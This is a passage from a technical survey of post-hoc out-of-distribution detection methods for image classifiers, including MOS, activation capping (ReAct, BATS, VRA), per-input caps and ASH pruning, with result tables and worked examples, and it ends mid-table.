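| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 | Test time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.29 | 76.96 | 3.1 |
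| Energy | 82.74 | 71.03 | 3.1 |
| KL matching | 83.82 | 54.30 | 20.6 |
| MOS | 90.11 | 39.97 | 3.2 |

Classification accuracy hardly changed, at 75.16% with groups and 75.20% without. MOS was also much less sensitive than MSP to the number of classes. When the number of classes increased from 50 to 1,000, FPR95 on iNaturalist rose from 21.02% to 63.36% for MSP and by 4.76 points for MOS.

The gain depends on how the classes are grouped. When Huang and Li formed eight groups by clustering the average feature vectors of the classes, FPR95 was 18.2 points lower than with MSP, about half the improvement from the taxonomy. Eight random groups of 125 classes each still beat MSP on three of the four OOD sets, but accuracy fell by almost one point. The random groups had softmax lists that were just as short on average, so shorter lists alone cannot explain the full gain from the taxonomy.

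Zhang and colleagues got much worse results from MOS. The table compares AUROC on near-OOD and far-OOD images.

| ID dataset | Network | MSP | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 69.84 / 80.46 |
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-50 | 76.02 / 85.23 | 72.85 / 82.75 |

Zhang and colleagues' far-OOD sets include iNaturalist and Textures, on which Huang and Li had measured AUROC gains of 10.6 and 6.8 points over MSP, so the choice of OOD images is unlikely to fully explain the difference in results. The two studies also used different networks and training. Zhang and colleagues' classifier had an ImageNet-1k accuracy of 72.81% with MOS and 76.18% without it, a loss that Huang and Li did not see. Huang and Li also found that retraining more than the last layer sometimes made OOD detection worse.

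The method itself may also contribute to the poor near-OOD results. The "others" class in the animal group is trained only on images of things that are not animals, so the model never learns to reject an unfamiliar animal.

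## Capping large activations at a level learned from training data

ReAct, short for rectified activations, deals with noise in a few very large activations, whereas top-M truncation deals with noise from the many small logits. Sun and colleagues averaged the activation of each of the 2,048 units (positions) in ResNet-50's feature vector over ImageNet-1k images and found nearly the same value for every unit. Over iNaturalist images, the averages varied much more between units, and some were very high. Such high activations can give an unfamiliar image large logits.

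ReAct's cap c is usually the 90th percentile of the activations pooled over all units and in-distribution images. The detector caps the activations, then computes the logits, and then computes the score from the logits.

In an invented example, an ID image has activations (1.2, 1.1, 0.8, 0.9), an OOD image has (4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and every weight of the top class is 1. The OOD image has the higher logit, 4.6 against 4.0. With a cap of 1, its logit drops to 1.6, while the ID image's drops only to 3.7.

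The cap also lowers activations in ID images, about 205 of the 2,048 in an average image when it is set at the 90th percentile. On ResNet-50, ReAct still reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43% over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The improvement was largest on iNaturalist (from 55.72% to 20.38%) and smallest on Textures (from 53.72% to 47.30%).

### Why the cap lowers OOD activations more

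Sun and colleagues model each ID activation as a rectified Gaussian, which is a draw from a normal distribution with every negative value replaced by zero. If the normal distribution has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a cap at c lowers the average activation by

σφ(t) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(t)), where t = (c − μ)/σ.

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. For OOD activations, they add a skewness parameter ε between −1 and 1. A negative ε stretches the upper half of the distribution by a factor of 1 − ε and compresses the lower half. The average reduction becomes

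(1 − ε)²σφ(t) − (1 − ε)(c − μ)(1 − Φ(t)), where t = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ).

With ε = 0, this reduces to the ID formula. The skewness is an assumption based on the observation that the distribution of unit averages had a heavier upper tail on all four OOD test sets. The table evaluates the formulas at μ = 0.5 and c = 1, the values Sun and colleagues use in their plot.

| Activations | σ | ε | Average before cap | Average after cap | Reduction |
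|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.5 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| OOD, more spread | 1 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| OOD, skewed | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| OOD, both | 1 | −0.4 | 1.18 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Spread and skewness each make the cap remove more from OOD activations. But even after capping, no OOD average in this example is below the ID average. The model explains why a cap moves scores in the right direction, but not why ID images score higher. That probably depends on which units are active, because an ID image tends to activate units with large weights for its class.

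The theory then moves from activations to logits. If the cap lowers every unit's average by the same amount, it lowers a class's average logit by that amount times the sum of the class's weights. The cap therefore lowers OOD logits more than ID logits if each class's weights have a positive sum, and would raise them more if the sum were negative.

Sun and colleagues say they can assume positive sums without loss of generality, because adding a constant k to every weight changes neither the probabilities nor the predicted class. But it changes the energy score by k times the sum of the activations. MSP stays the same, but it is also unaffected by any drop that all logits share, so the argument does not explain why capping would improve MSP. In the experiments, capping improved MSP less than energy. Average FPR95 on the four ImageNet-1k test sets fell by 8.7 points for MSP, from 66.95% to 58.28%,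 and by 27 points for energy.

Positive sums are sufficient but not necessary, and the main experiments did not impose them. Sun and colleagues report that detection also improved when they added a constant to the weights to make the sums positive.

### Mismatched batch normalization

Sun and colleagues suggest that batch normalization causes the outsized activations. This type of layer standardizes each unit's values and then applies a learned scale and shift:

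output = scale × (value − training mean)/(training standard deviation) + shift

A trained network normalizes each unit's values with a fixed mean and standard deviation estimated from ID data. Suppose one unit has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, with a scale of 1 and a shift of 0. If its values average 3 on OOD images, its outputs average 4, compared with 0 on ID images.

To test this explanation, Sun and colleagues recomputed the means and standard deviations on a batch of OOD images. The unit averages then looked like those of ID data, which shows that the statistics affect the peaks. AUROC, averaged over the four test sets, was 97.1% with the recomputed statistics, 93.0% with ReAct and 86.2% with neither. The 97.1% is hard to interpret as a measure of detection because the procedure requires knowing which images are OOD and processes them differently from ID images, which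 could itself help to separate the two groups.

Mismatched statistics cannot be the only cause. Networks with group normalization or weight normalization store no such training-set averages, yet Sun and colleagues found similar peaks in them. ReAct reduced average FPR95 from 66.28% to 51.58% with group normalization and from 50.34% to 26.80% with weight normalization. Capping can also fail in networks that do use batch normalization. In *VRA*, Xu, Lian and colleagues (2023) found that ReAct made the energy score worse at detection on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, both with and without batch normalization.

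### Choosing the percentile

The table shows Sun and colleagues' results for ResNet-50 at different caps, averaged over the four OOD test sets.

| Percentile | Cap c | FPR95 | AUROC | ID accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | – | 58.41 | 86.17 | 75.08 |
| 99th | 2.25 | 44.57 | 90.45 | 75.12 |
| 95th | 1.50 | 35.39 | 92.39 | 74.76 |
| 90th | 1.00 | 31.43 | 92.95 | 73.75 |
| 85th | 0.84 | 34.08 | 92.05 | 72.91 |
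| 80th | 0.72 | 41.51 | 89.54 | 71.93 |
| 65th | 0.50 | 74.62 | 74.14 | 67.14 |
| 10th | 0.06 | 74.70 | 57.55 | 1.22 |

Capping only the highest 1% of activations gives about half of the best reduction in FPR95, without reducing accuracy. This is good evidence that the harmful noise is in the largest values. FPR95 stays within four points of the best result when the cap is between the 85th and 95th percentiles, but at the 65th it is 16 points worse than with no cap. A cap that low also removes ordinary differences between activations, which the classifier needs, so accuracy falls by eight points. Classifying from the original activations would restore the accuracy but would not fix the out-of-distribution score.

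Sun and colleagues chose the percentile from the seven in the table by measuring FPR95 on images of Gaussian noise, in which every pixel value is a random draw. They used these images in place of OOD data during tuning, so the choice did not depend on the test sets. The 90th percentile was best on both the noise images and the test sets. Gaussian noise also produces skewed, unusually large activations in ResNet-50, which may be why it is a good substitute for OOD data. It would be a poor substitute for OOD images that lack this pattern.

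The cap's effect depends on the layer as well as the percentile. When Sun and colleagues applied ReAct after the first, second or third block of ResNet-50, FPR95 was 84.83%, 76.25% and 63.87% respectively, all worse than with no cap. They attribute this to early layers responding to simple features, such as edges, that ID and OOD images share. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) applied a 90th-percentile cap before the last max-pooling layer of VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks. The cap worsened the average result of all nine scores tested, although it brought some of them into the leading group on CIFAR-100.

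### Results on smaller datasets

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, results depend heavily on the network and the test setup. Sun and colleagues found that capping a ResNet-18's activations reduced the energy score's FPR95 from 35.60% to 32.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 71.93% to 59.61% on CIFAR-100. Guglielmo and Masana used the OpenOOD test sets and networks and found that capping slightly worsened FPR95 on CIFAR-10, from 48.24% to 51.12%, and improved it by only 1.3 points on CIFAR-100.

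Two studies of DenseNet-101, another convolutional network, report very different results for ReAct on CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 26.55% for energy and 26.45% for ReAct over six OOD sets. *Towards Optimal Feature-Shaping Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports 31.72% for energy and 82.00% for ReAct over the same six sets and two more.

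The two extra sets cannot explain this. Even if ReAct had accepted every image in them, the first study's results would give an average of only about 45%. Since the energy results are fairly close, the most likely explanation is a different value of c. The ResNet-50 sweep shows that too low a cap can worsen results this much.

### BATS: a separate range for each unit

ReAct uses one cap for all units, although some units are normally much more active than others. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, proposed BATS, which limits each unit to a range around its own training mean:

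μ − λσ to μ + λσ

BATS moves values outside the range to the nearest limit. The network already stores μ and σ as the learned shift and scale of its batch normalization layer. BATS therefore needs no training images to find the ranges, only a choice of λ, which is the same for all units. For networks without batch normalization, Zhu and colleagues suggest estimating the ranges from training images.

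Suppose one unit has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A shared cap of 1 would leave an activation of 0.9 in the first unit unchanged, although it is seven standard deviations above the mean, and would lower an average activation in the second. With λ = 2, BATS lowers the 0.9 to 0.4 and leaves the average activation in the second unit unchanged. It would also raise a zero in the second unit to 0.4. For units whose lower limit is negative, BATS acts only as a cap, because the ReLU that follows sets all negative values to zero.

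Zhu and colleagues justify the method by its effect on ID data. The classifier rarely sees extreme activations during training, so they expect its response to them to be unreliable. Limiting them reduces the variance of the features and should leave fewer ID images with unusual scores. The cost is bias, since the limits also shift the average activation. If a unit's values are normally distributed before the ReLU, limiting them multiplies their variance by

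C(λ) = erf(λ/√2) − √(2/π) λ exp(−λ²/2) + λ²(1 − erf(λ/√2)),

where erf(λ/√2) is the share of values within λ standard deviations of the mean. After the ReLU, the average activation changes by

σ(λ − λΦ(λ) − φ(λ)).

This is always negative, and its size equals the reduction in ReAct's formula for ID data with c = μ + λσ.

| λ | Share of variance that remains | Change in average activation |
|---|---|---|
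| 0.5 | 19% | −0.198σ |
| 1 | 52% | −0.083σ |
| 2 | 92% | −0.008σ |
| 3 | 99.5% | −0.0004σ |

Halving the variance adds a bias of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but lowering λ further soon adds much more. The formulas don't describe OOD activations, so they can't be used to find the best λ for detection. Zhu and colleagues found by experiment that a very small λ makes detection worse and a very large one has no effect.

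The table compares average FPR95 on the same four OOD sets that Sun and colleagues used.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | BATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 58.16 | 32.22 | 27.11 |
| DenseNet-121 | 50.85 | 35.45 | 29.54 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 60.00 | 46.70 | 41.09 |

On ResNet-50, most of BATS's advantage over ReAct comes from Textures, where BATS reduced FPR95 from 51.31% to 38.90%. It also reduced FPR95 from 17.77% to 12.57% on iNaturalist, which has far fewer mislabelled images. The two methods performed almost equally on Places.

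Neither BATS nor ReAct helps on every OOD set. When a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 was tested with Tiny ImageNet as the OOD set, FPR95 was 15.18% for plain energy, 17.75% for BATS and 22.80% for ReAct.

Separate ranges also seem safer in early layers. Applying BATS after any one of the first three blocks of ResNet-50 changed FPR95 by less than five points. Applying it after all four blocks gave an FPR95 of 26.12%, slightly better than applying it after the last block alone.

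The assumption of normally distributed values is questionable. Gao, He and colleagues (2025) found strong skewness in many units, which can put the limits in the wrong place. Their method, TSRE, adjusts the width of each unit's range according to how active the unit is and how well it separates the classes, then lowers both limits by the unit's skewness. But skewness is dimensionless, while the limits are on the same scale as the activations, so the same skewness moves the limits equally far for a unit whose activations rarely exceed 0.2 and for one whose activations often reach 2.

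### VRA: zeroing low activations as well

Xu and colleagues asked whether capping is the best way to change activations. They looked for a function g that widens the gap between average ID and OOD activations while changing ID activations as little as possible. It minimizes

E_in[(g(a) − a)²] − 2κ(E_in[g(a)] − E_out[g(a)]),

where E_in and E_out are averages over ID and OOD activations, and κ sets the importance of the gap. Each value of a can be treated separately, which leads to the solution

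g(a) = a + κ(1 − p_out(a)/p_in(a)).

Here p_in(a) and p_out(a) measure how common the value a is in ID and OOD data. With κ = 0.5, for example, the function lowers a value by 0.5 if it is twice as common in OOD data as in ID data, and raises it by 0.25 if it is half as common.

When Xu and colleagues estimated these frequencies for ImageNet-1k and several OOD sets, the solution lowered both very small and very large activations and raised those in between. Their method, VRA (variational rectified activation), approximates this by setting activations below α to zero, leaving those between α and β unchanged, and capping the rest at β. With α = 0.35 and β = 2, the activations (4, 0.1, 1, 0, 0.5, 0.2) become (2, 0, 1, 0, 0.5, 0). A variant, VRA+, also adds a constant to the middle range.

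VRA sets the thresholds α and β separately for each unit, as quantiles of that unit's activations on ID data. Xu and colleagues tuned the quantiles on Gaussian noise images, as Sun and colleagues had done. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they set the lowest 60% of activations to zero and capped the highest 5%. Using the same two thresholds for all units raised FPR95 from 17.74% to 19.44% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.12% to 56.35% on CIFAR-100.

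The next table gives average FPR95 for networks trained on ImageNet-1k, again over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Network | Energy | ReAct | VRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 58.59 | 36.36 | 34.87 |
| ResNet-50 | 58.40 | 31.43 | 25.49 |
| RegNet | 59.46 | 34.65 | 26.18 |
| VGG-16 | 54.33 | 67.81 | 32.99 |
| VGG-16 with batch normalization | 50.49 | 59.02 | 35.12 |

VRA's advantage is largest on the two VGG networks, where ReAct fails. Small activations may add more noise in these networks, but VRA's separate thresholds for each unit could also explain the difference.

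On ResNet-50, VRA's whole advantage over ReAct comes from the Textures test set, where it reduced FPR95 from 47.30% to 21.47%. Its average over the other three sets was slightly worse than ReAct's, at 26.8% compared with 26.1%. The Textures result is also suspiciously low. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that about a quarter of the Textures images contain ImageNet-1k objects, so a detector that accepted those as readily as other ID images would have an FPR95 of about 24% from those images alone. VRA+ did better than ReAct even without Textures, averaging 24.5% on the other three sets.

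To see how much better a different function could be, Xu and colleagues computed g from the actual OOD data. FPR95 on ImageNet-1k fell to 3.50% with all the data and to 13.09% with a random 1%. The 3.50% figure probably overstates what is possible, because they estimated the frequencies from the same images they tested on.

VRA's objective, like ReAct's theory, uses average activations but not the classifier's weights. Another variant, VRA++, adds a weighted sum of the reshaped activations to the energy score. Adding a constant to every classifier weight, as in Sun and colleagues' argument, has a similar effect. VRA++ reduced FPR95 on ResNet-50 to 18.63%.

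### Optimizing the whole curve

Zhao and colleagues divided the range of activations into 100 intervals and computed a multiplier for each, instead of choosing a cap by hand. Each multiplier is proportional to how much the activations in its interval contribute to the top logit, averaged over ID images, so the method needs no OOD data. Very large activations are rare and contribute little on average, so they get small multipliers, which has much the same effect as a cap.

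Multipliers computed with real OOD images from iNaturalist gave a similar curve for ResNet-50. ReAct and VRA both approximate this curve, except that the curve reverses the sign of low activations instead of setting them to zero. Leaving out the OOD data changed AUROC by less than 0.4 points on seven of eight test sets. On the eighth, ImageNet-O, AUROC fell from 70.19% to 59.33%.

Even with a single interval, which discards only the top and bottom 0.1% of values, the method was far better than the plain energy score. Removing values near zero hardly changes the logits, so nearly all of this gain must come from removing the largest activations.

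Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that the best function for transforming activations depends on the OOD data. They looked for the function that best separates ID and OOD activations, with a penalty for keeping too much information about the original values. With a strong penalty, the function levels off at high activations, like a cap, for all three OOD distributions they tried. Setting small values to zero was best only when the OOD distribution had heavier tails than a normal one. They assumed that ID activations are normally distributed, but Gao and colleagues found that they are skewed.

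The practical method, PLF, is a curve of three straight segments with seven parameters. Two of the parameters place the breakpoints at quantiles of pooled ID activations. An automatic search tunes all seven on validation images, including OOD images. For the two ImageNet benchmarks, the OOD validation images come from OpenImage-O, which is also one of the test sets, so the tuning data resemble part of the test data.

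Guglielmo and Masana's method, RAS, has nothing to tune. It sorts the activations of each ID image and averages them by rank. For a new image, it replaces the largest activation with the average largest value, the second largest with the average second largest, and so on. Every image then has the same set of values, so the score depends only on which units rank high. RAS raises some activations and lowers others, and Guglielmo and Masana found that each change helped on its own.

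The table combines average AUROC from the two papers, which used the same OpenOOD benchmarks.

| ID dataset | Energy | ReAct | VRA | PLF | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.00 | 89.31 | 89.31 | 91.40 | 90.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.15 | 80.52 | 80.53 | 80.60 | 82.09 |
| ImageNet-200 | 87.51 | 88.13 | 88.26 | 89.60 | 89.51 |
| ImageNet-1k | 84.03 | 87.15 | 87.77 | 89.00 | 86.55 |

The simple cap provides more than half of PLF's gain on ImageNet-1k, but only about a third on ImageNet-200 and none on CIFAR-10. VRA's lead over ReAct is at most 0.6 points here, much smaller than its results on the four older test sets suggest.

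## Setting the cap from the single input

ReAct needs ID images to set its cap. Liu, Lochman and Zach also tested a version called ReAct*, which instead takes the cap from the activations of the image it is scoring. In the table, q is the chosen quantile, N is the number of training images and D is the number of activations per image.

| | ReAct | ReAct* |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Training-set | Per-input |
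| Activations used to find the cap | All N × D activations of the training images | The D activations of the current image |
| Capped activations | min(z, b), where a share q of the pooled activations is below b | min(z, b*), where a share q of the image's own activations is below b* |
| Units capped | Varies by image, averaging (1 − q)D on ID data | About (1 − q)D in every image |

The last row shows the important difference. A training-set cap changes many units in an image with many high activations and few or none in other images, so the amount it removes depends on how unusual the image is.

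In this invented example, each image has five activations and every weight of the top class is 1, so the top logit is the sum of the activations. The training-set cap is 1.8, and the per-input cap is the image's second-largest activation.

| Image | Activations | Logit, no cap | Logit, training-set cap | Logit, per-input cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | (1.8, 1.6, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4) | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
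| OOD | (4, 3.8, 3, 0.2, 0) | 11.0 | 5.6 | 10.8 |

The training-set cap removes nothing from the ID image and 5.4 from the OOD image, which ranks them correctly. The per-input cap removes 0.2 from each, so the gap between them doesn't change.

Doubling all of an image's activations also doubles its per-input cap, so the capped activations double too. A per-input cap therefore cannot correct activations that are too high overall. It works best on an isolated peak, such as the 10 in (10, 1, 1, 1, 1), which it would reduce to 1.

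### What a quantile of 0.9995 does

Liu, Lochman and Zach set q to 0.9995 for ReAct*. Common software computes a quantile by sorting the values and interpolating linearly between neighbors. If their code does the same, the cap lies (1 − q)(D − 1) positions below the largest activation. The table shows the result for their six networks and the change in the energy score's average AUROC over OpenImage-O, Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O.

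| Network | D | Positions below the largest | Effect on the activations | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 768 | 0.38 | Largest moves 38% of the way to the second largest | 0.00 |
| DeiT | 768 | 0.38 | Same as for ViT | +0.01 |
| Swin | 1,024 | 0.51 | Largest moves 51% of the way to the second largest | −0.01 |
| BiT | 2,048 | 1.02 | Largest drops to about the second largest | +0.23 |
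| ResNet-50-D | 2,048 | 1.02 | Same as for BiT | +0.30 |
| RepVGG | 2,560 | 1.28 | Two largest drop to just below the second largest | +1.31 |

A change this small can hardly affect the logits. Suppose an image's two largest activations are 5 and 4.5, and the largest has a weight of 0.1 in a class's logit. The cap lowers that logit by about 0.05 if there are 2,048 activations and by about 0.02 if there are 768.

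Average AUROC over the six networks rose only from 80.08% to 80.39%, and RepVGG accounts for more than two thirds of that gain. On ViT, AUROC stayed at 94.89% and FPR95 rose from 22.54% to 22.83%. The gains are larger in the networks with more activations, as the calculation predicts, but the three with the fewest are also the three transformers, so the difference could be due to architecture.

These results show that capping about one unit per image does very little, but they leave open whether a lower per-input quantile would also fail. At 0.9, for example, ReAct* would cap about 205 of 2,048 units in every image, and the amount removed would depend on how far those units exceed the rest.

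### The training-set cap in the same study

For ReAct, Liu, Lochman and Zach set q to 0.999, which caps on average about two of the 2,048 activations in an ID image, far fewer than at ReAct's usual 90th percentile. ReAct still had a much larger effect than the per-input cap. The table gives the AUROC and FPR95 reported in the paper's supplement for the energy score, averaged over the same four OOD sets.

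| Network | No cap | Per-input cap | Training-set cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 77.44 / 81.80 | 77.67 / 81.67 | 79.77 / 78.37 |
| ResNet-50-D | 71.25 / 78.01 | 71.55 / 77.70 | 77.68 / 66.45 |
| RepVGG | 76.29 / 79.11 | 77.60 / 78.57 | 65.42 / 96.29 |
| DeiT | 72.81 / 69.88 | 72.82 / 69.87 | 73.95 / 68.39 |
| Swin | 87.81 / 34.96 | 87.80 / 35.02 | 88.33 / 34.01 |
| ViT | 94.89 / 22.54 | 94.89 / 22.83 | 95.13 / 21.93 |
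| Average | 80.08 / 61.05 | 80.39 / 60.94 | 80.05 / 60.91 |

The training-set cap improved five of the six networks, but it lowered RepVGG's AUROC by almost 11 points, which cancelled the gains on the other five. RepVGG's FPR95 of 96.29% is worse than chance. Without RepVGG, the average AUROC gain is 2.1 points for the training-set cap and 0.1 for the per-input cap, which is safer only because it changes so little.

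The training-set cap did not help on SUN and Places either. Average AUROC over the six networks fell from 78.11% without a cap to 75.93% with one.

The main paper gives better ReAct results than the supplement for two networks, with 83.66% AUROC and 64.44% FPR95 for BiT and 90.16% and 31.34% for Swin. The results for the other four networks are the same in both documents. The main paper gives the quantile as 0.999, but the supplement uses 0.99 as its example when defining ReAct, so the two sets of results may come from different quantiles. With the main paper's figures for BiT and Swin, the average AUROC would be 81.00%, a gain of 0.9 points over no cap.

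### Capping before GEN

Liu, Lochman and Zach also tried both caps as a first step before GEN. The next table gives average AUROC, again from the supplement.

| Network | GEN | GEN with per-input cap | GEN with training-set cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 80.00 | 80.22 | 84.56 |
| ResNet-50-D | 82.75 | 82.80 | 84.58 |
| RepVGG | 81.33 | 82.88 | 86.32 |
| DeiT | 84.61 | 84.60 | 84.65 |
| Swin | 91.46 | 91.45 | 91.85 |
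| ViT | 94.31 | 94.31 | 94.48 |
| Published average | 85.74 | 86.04 | 87.25 |

The published average of 87.25% matches the main paper's results, which are lower than the rows above for BiT (81.96%), Swin (91.54%) and ViT (94.44%). The rows above average 87.74%. In either version, the training-set cap adds 1.5 to 2 points to GEN's average AUROC, nearly all of it from the three convolutional networks. The published average FPR95 is 54.53% for GEN alone, 54.52% with the per-input cap and 51.83% with the training-set cap.

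On RepVGG, the training-set cap that ruined the energy score improved GEN's AUROC by five points and reduced its FPR95 from 66.00% to 56.08%. A likely reason is that GEN depends only on the differences between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level.

For example, suppose an ID image has logits (8, 3, 2) and an OOD image has (7, 5, 4), which gives energy scores of 8.01 and 7.17. If a cap lowers all three ID logits by 3 and leaves the OOD logits unchanged, the ID image's energy score drops to 5.01, and the detector wrongly ranks the OOD image as more in-distribution. The probabilities stay the same, so GEN is unaffected. On RepVGG, the cap may have distorted the level of the logits in this way while making the differences between them more informative.

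### The Multi-Method Ensemble

In *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Rakotoarivony (2025) combined ReAct, VRA and SCALE with eight scores on ImageNet-1k to test whether changing the activations also helps other scores. SCALE multiplies all of an image's activations by a factor computed from those activations, so it adjusts to each input but does not cap the activations.

Rakotoarivony reports that every score benefited except the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features are from each class's average features. Changing the activations can distort those distances. But the energy score did not benefit on ViT, where adding ReAct lowered average AUROC across iNaturalist, Places, SUN and Textures from 93.28% to 93.26% and raised FPR95 from 29.13% to 29.74%.

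The Multi-Method Ensemble (MME) multiplies several scores together:

- an exponential term that combines the energy score after SCALE with the *ViM* score after VRA
- a score based on the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, after VRA
- a score based on how well the main directions of variation in the training features can reconstruct the image's features, after VRA
- a score based on the distance to the nearest class average, using the original activations
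- a factor of 2 if the classifier and the nearest class average agree on the class, and 1 otherwise.

The agreement factor helps because the two predictions match more often on ID images. With BiT, they agreed on 74% of ImageNet-1k images but on only 32% to 52% of images in the four OOD sets.

Rakotoarivony also gives a proof that a product of scores separates ID and OOD data at least as well as the best single score. The proof assumes that the scores vary together at least as strongly on ID data as on OOD data, and it measures separation by the difference between the mean ID and OOD scores. Multiplying a score by 2 doubles this difference but leaves the ranking and AUROC unchanged. The proof therefore does not show that the product is a better detector, so the evidence for MME is its experimental results.

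| Method | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 83.84 / 70.72 | 93.28 / 29.13 |
| Energy with ReAct | 90.61 / 48.11 | 93.26 / 29.74 |
| Energy with VRA | 90.61 / 48.11 | 94.16 / 27.14 |
| Energy with SCALE | 92.81 / 35.94 | 93.75 / 27.67 |
| MME | 94.10 / 27.57 | 94.28 / 26.14 |

MME has the best averages on both networks, but on ViT its AUROC is only 0.12 points higher than that of VRA with the energy score. The BiT results for ReAct and VRA are identical on all four OOD sets. Either VRA's lower threshold had no effect on this network or one row is a copy of the other, so the two rows should not count as separate results.

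In an appendix, Rakotoarivony tested how much the changes to the activations contribute to MME on ViT by altering one component at a time. Average AUROC stayed between 93.58% and 94.31%. Removing VRA from any one of the three components lowered AUROC by at most 0.04 points, while removing SCALE from the energy component lowered it by 0.46. Capping any single component therefore barely affects the ensemble on ViT. It may matter more on BiT, where capping alone raised the energy score's AUROC by almost seven points.

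### What each threshold requires in deployment

Both kinds of cap need access to the activations and the final layer, so unlike GEN alone, neither works with a classifier that returns only probabilities.

| Method | ID images needed to prepare it | Classifier access | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEN | None | Probabilities | γ and M |
| Per-input cap | None | Activations and final layer | Quantile |
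| Training-set cap | Unlabelled | Activations and final layer | Quantile |
| RAS | Unlabelled | Activations and final layer | None |

RAS needs ID images to compute its averages by rank, but Guglielmo and Masana found that a small number is enough, and the images need not come from the training set.

Any detector meant to accept 95% of ID images needs some of them to set its decision threshold, and the same images can usually provide a cap, so avoiding ID data is only a limited advantage. With 2,048 activations per image, 1,000 images give about two million values, of which about 2,000 lie above the 0.999 quantile. A per-input cap makes more sense when the operator has no ID images, or when the network changes so often that recomputing a stored cap is impractical.

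Choosing the quantile is harder without OOD images. ReAct and VRA choose it using images of pure noise. *Catalyst* (2026), which also sets its cap from the training set, instead adds Gaussian noise to ID images and picks the percentile that best separates the noisy images from the originals.

In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to tune ReAct's cap. The first used images of pure noise, and the second used ID images with small changes designed to mislead the classifier. For the third, they retrained the network without some of its classes and treated images of those classes as OOD. The table shows their AUROC averaged over the OOD test sets.

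| ID dataset and network | Noise | Misleading changes | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 76.8 | 79.2 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet-1k, ResNet-50 | 87.2 | 85.0 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet-1k, MobileNet-V2 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 81.5 |

Pure noise was the best choice for ResNet-50 and the worst for the other two networks, so its success in the original ReAct experiments does not carry over to every classifier. Held-out classes were never the worst choice. On ResNet-50, they came close to tuning with real OOD images. Their AUROC was 77.44% against 77.38% on near-OOD sets and 92.64% against 93.67% on far-OOD sets.

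But this approach loses much of the convenience of a post-hoc method. For ImageNet-1k, Mondal and colleagues held out six different numbers of classes, with five random selections for each, which means training 30 extra networks to choose one cap.

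## Removing the smallest activations of each input

A cap set from each image's own activations had almost no effect on detection. ASH, proposed by Djurisic and colleagues, also sets a threshold for each input, but it removes the smallest activations, often 90% of them, and most versions change the rest. On ImageNet-1k with ResNet-50, ASH cut the energy score's FPR95 by more than half. Djurisic and colleagues could not fully explain this improvement and invited other researchers to do so. Later researchers disagree about whether the pruning itself helps.

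### Three versions of ASH

Every version first prunes the image's activations below their p-th percentile. The versions differ in what they do with the surviving activations.

- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
- ASH-B sets each of them to s/n, where s is the sum of all activations before pruning and n is the number of survivors.
- ASH-S multiplies each of them by exp(r), where r is the sum before pruning divided by the sum after it.

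The classifier then computes the logits and the energy score from the result.

The activations 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5 add up to 8. Pruning at the 75th percentile keeps only 2 and 3.5, which add up to 5.5. The ratio r of the sum before pruning to the sum after is therefore 8/5.5 ≈ 1.45, and ASH-S multiplies the two remaining activations by exp(r) ≈ 4.3, which gives 8.6 and 15.0. The flatter set 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 also adds up to 8, but its top two add up to only 2.5, so r is 3.2 and the factor is about 24.5.

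The table shows the sum of the activations after each treatment, where Q is the original sum. If every weight of the top class is 1, these sums are also the top logits.

| Treatment | Formula | Peaked activations | Flat activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Q | 8 | 8 |
| ASH-P | Q/r | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| ASH-B | Q | 8 | 8 |
| ASH-S | Q × exp(r)/r | 23.6 | 61.3 |
| Scaling by exp(r) without pruning | Q × exp(r) | 34.3 | 196.3 |

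Pruning removes a smaller share of the total from peaked activations than from flat ones, but ASH-S then scales the flat ones up by more. Let r be the sum of the activations before pruning divided by the sum after. The scaling always has the larger effect, because exp(r)/r grows with r when r is above 1, and r cannot be below 1 if no activation is negative. In ResNet-50, OOD images tend to have more peaked activations because of the outsized values that ReAct caps, so ID images tend to get the larger factor.

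The small activations affect ASH-S even though it removes them, because the sum before pruning includes them. If the six smallest activations in the peaked example each increase by 0.2, exp(r) increases from 4.3 to 5.3.

### How much pruning contributes

The next table gives Djurisic and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, averaged over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures.

| Treatment | Percentile | FPR95 | AUROC |
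|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | – | 58.41 | 86.17 |
| ASH-P | 60 | 50.32 | 89.04 |
| ASH-S with r as the factor | 90 | 36.72 | 92.31 |
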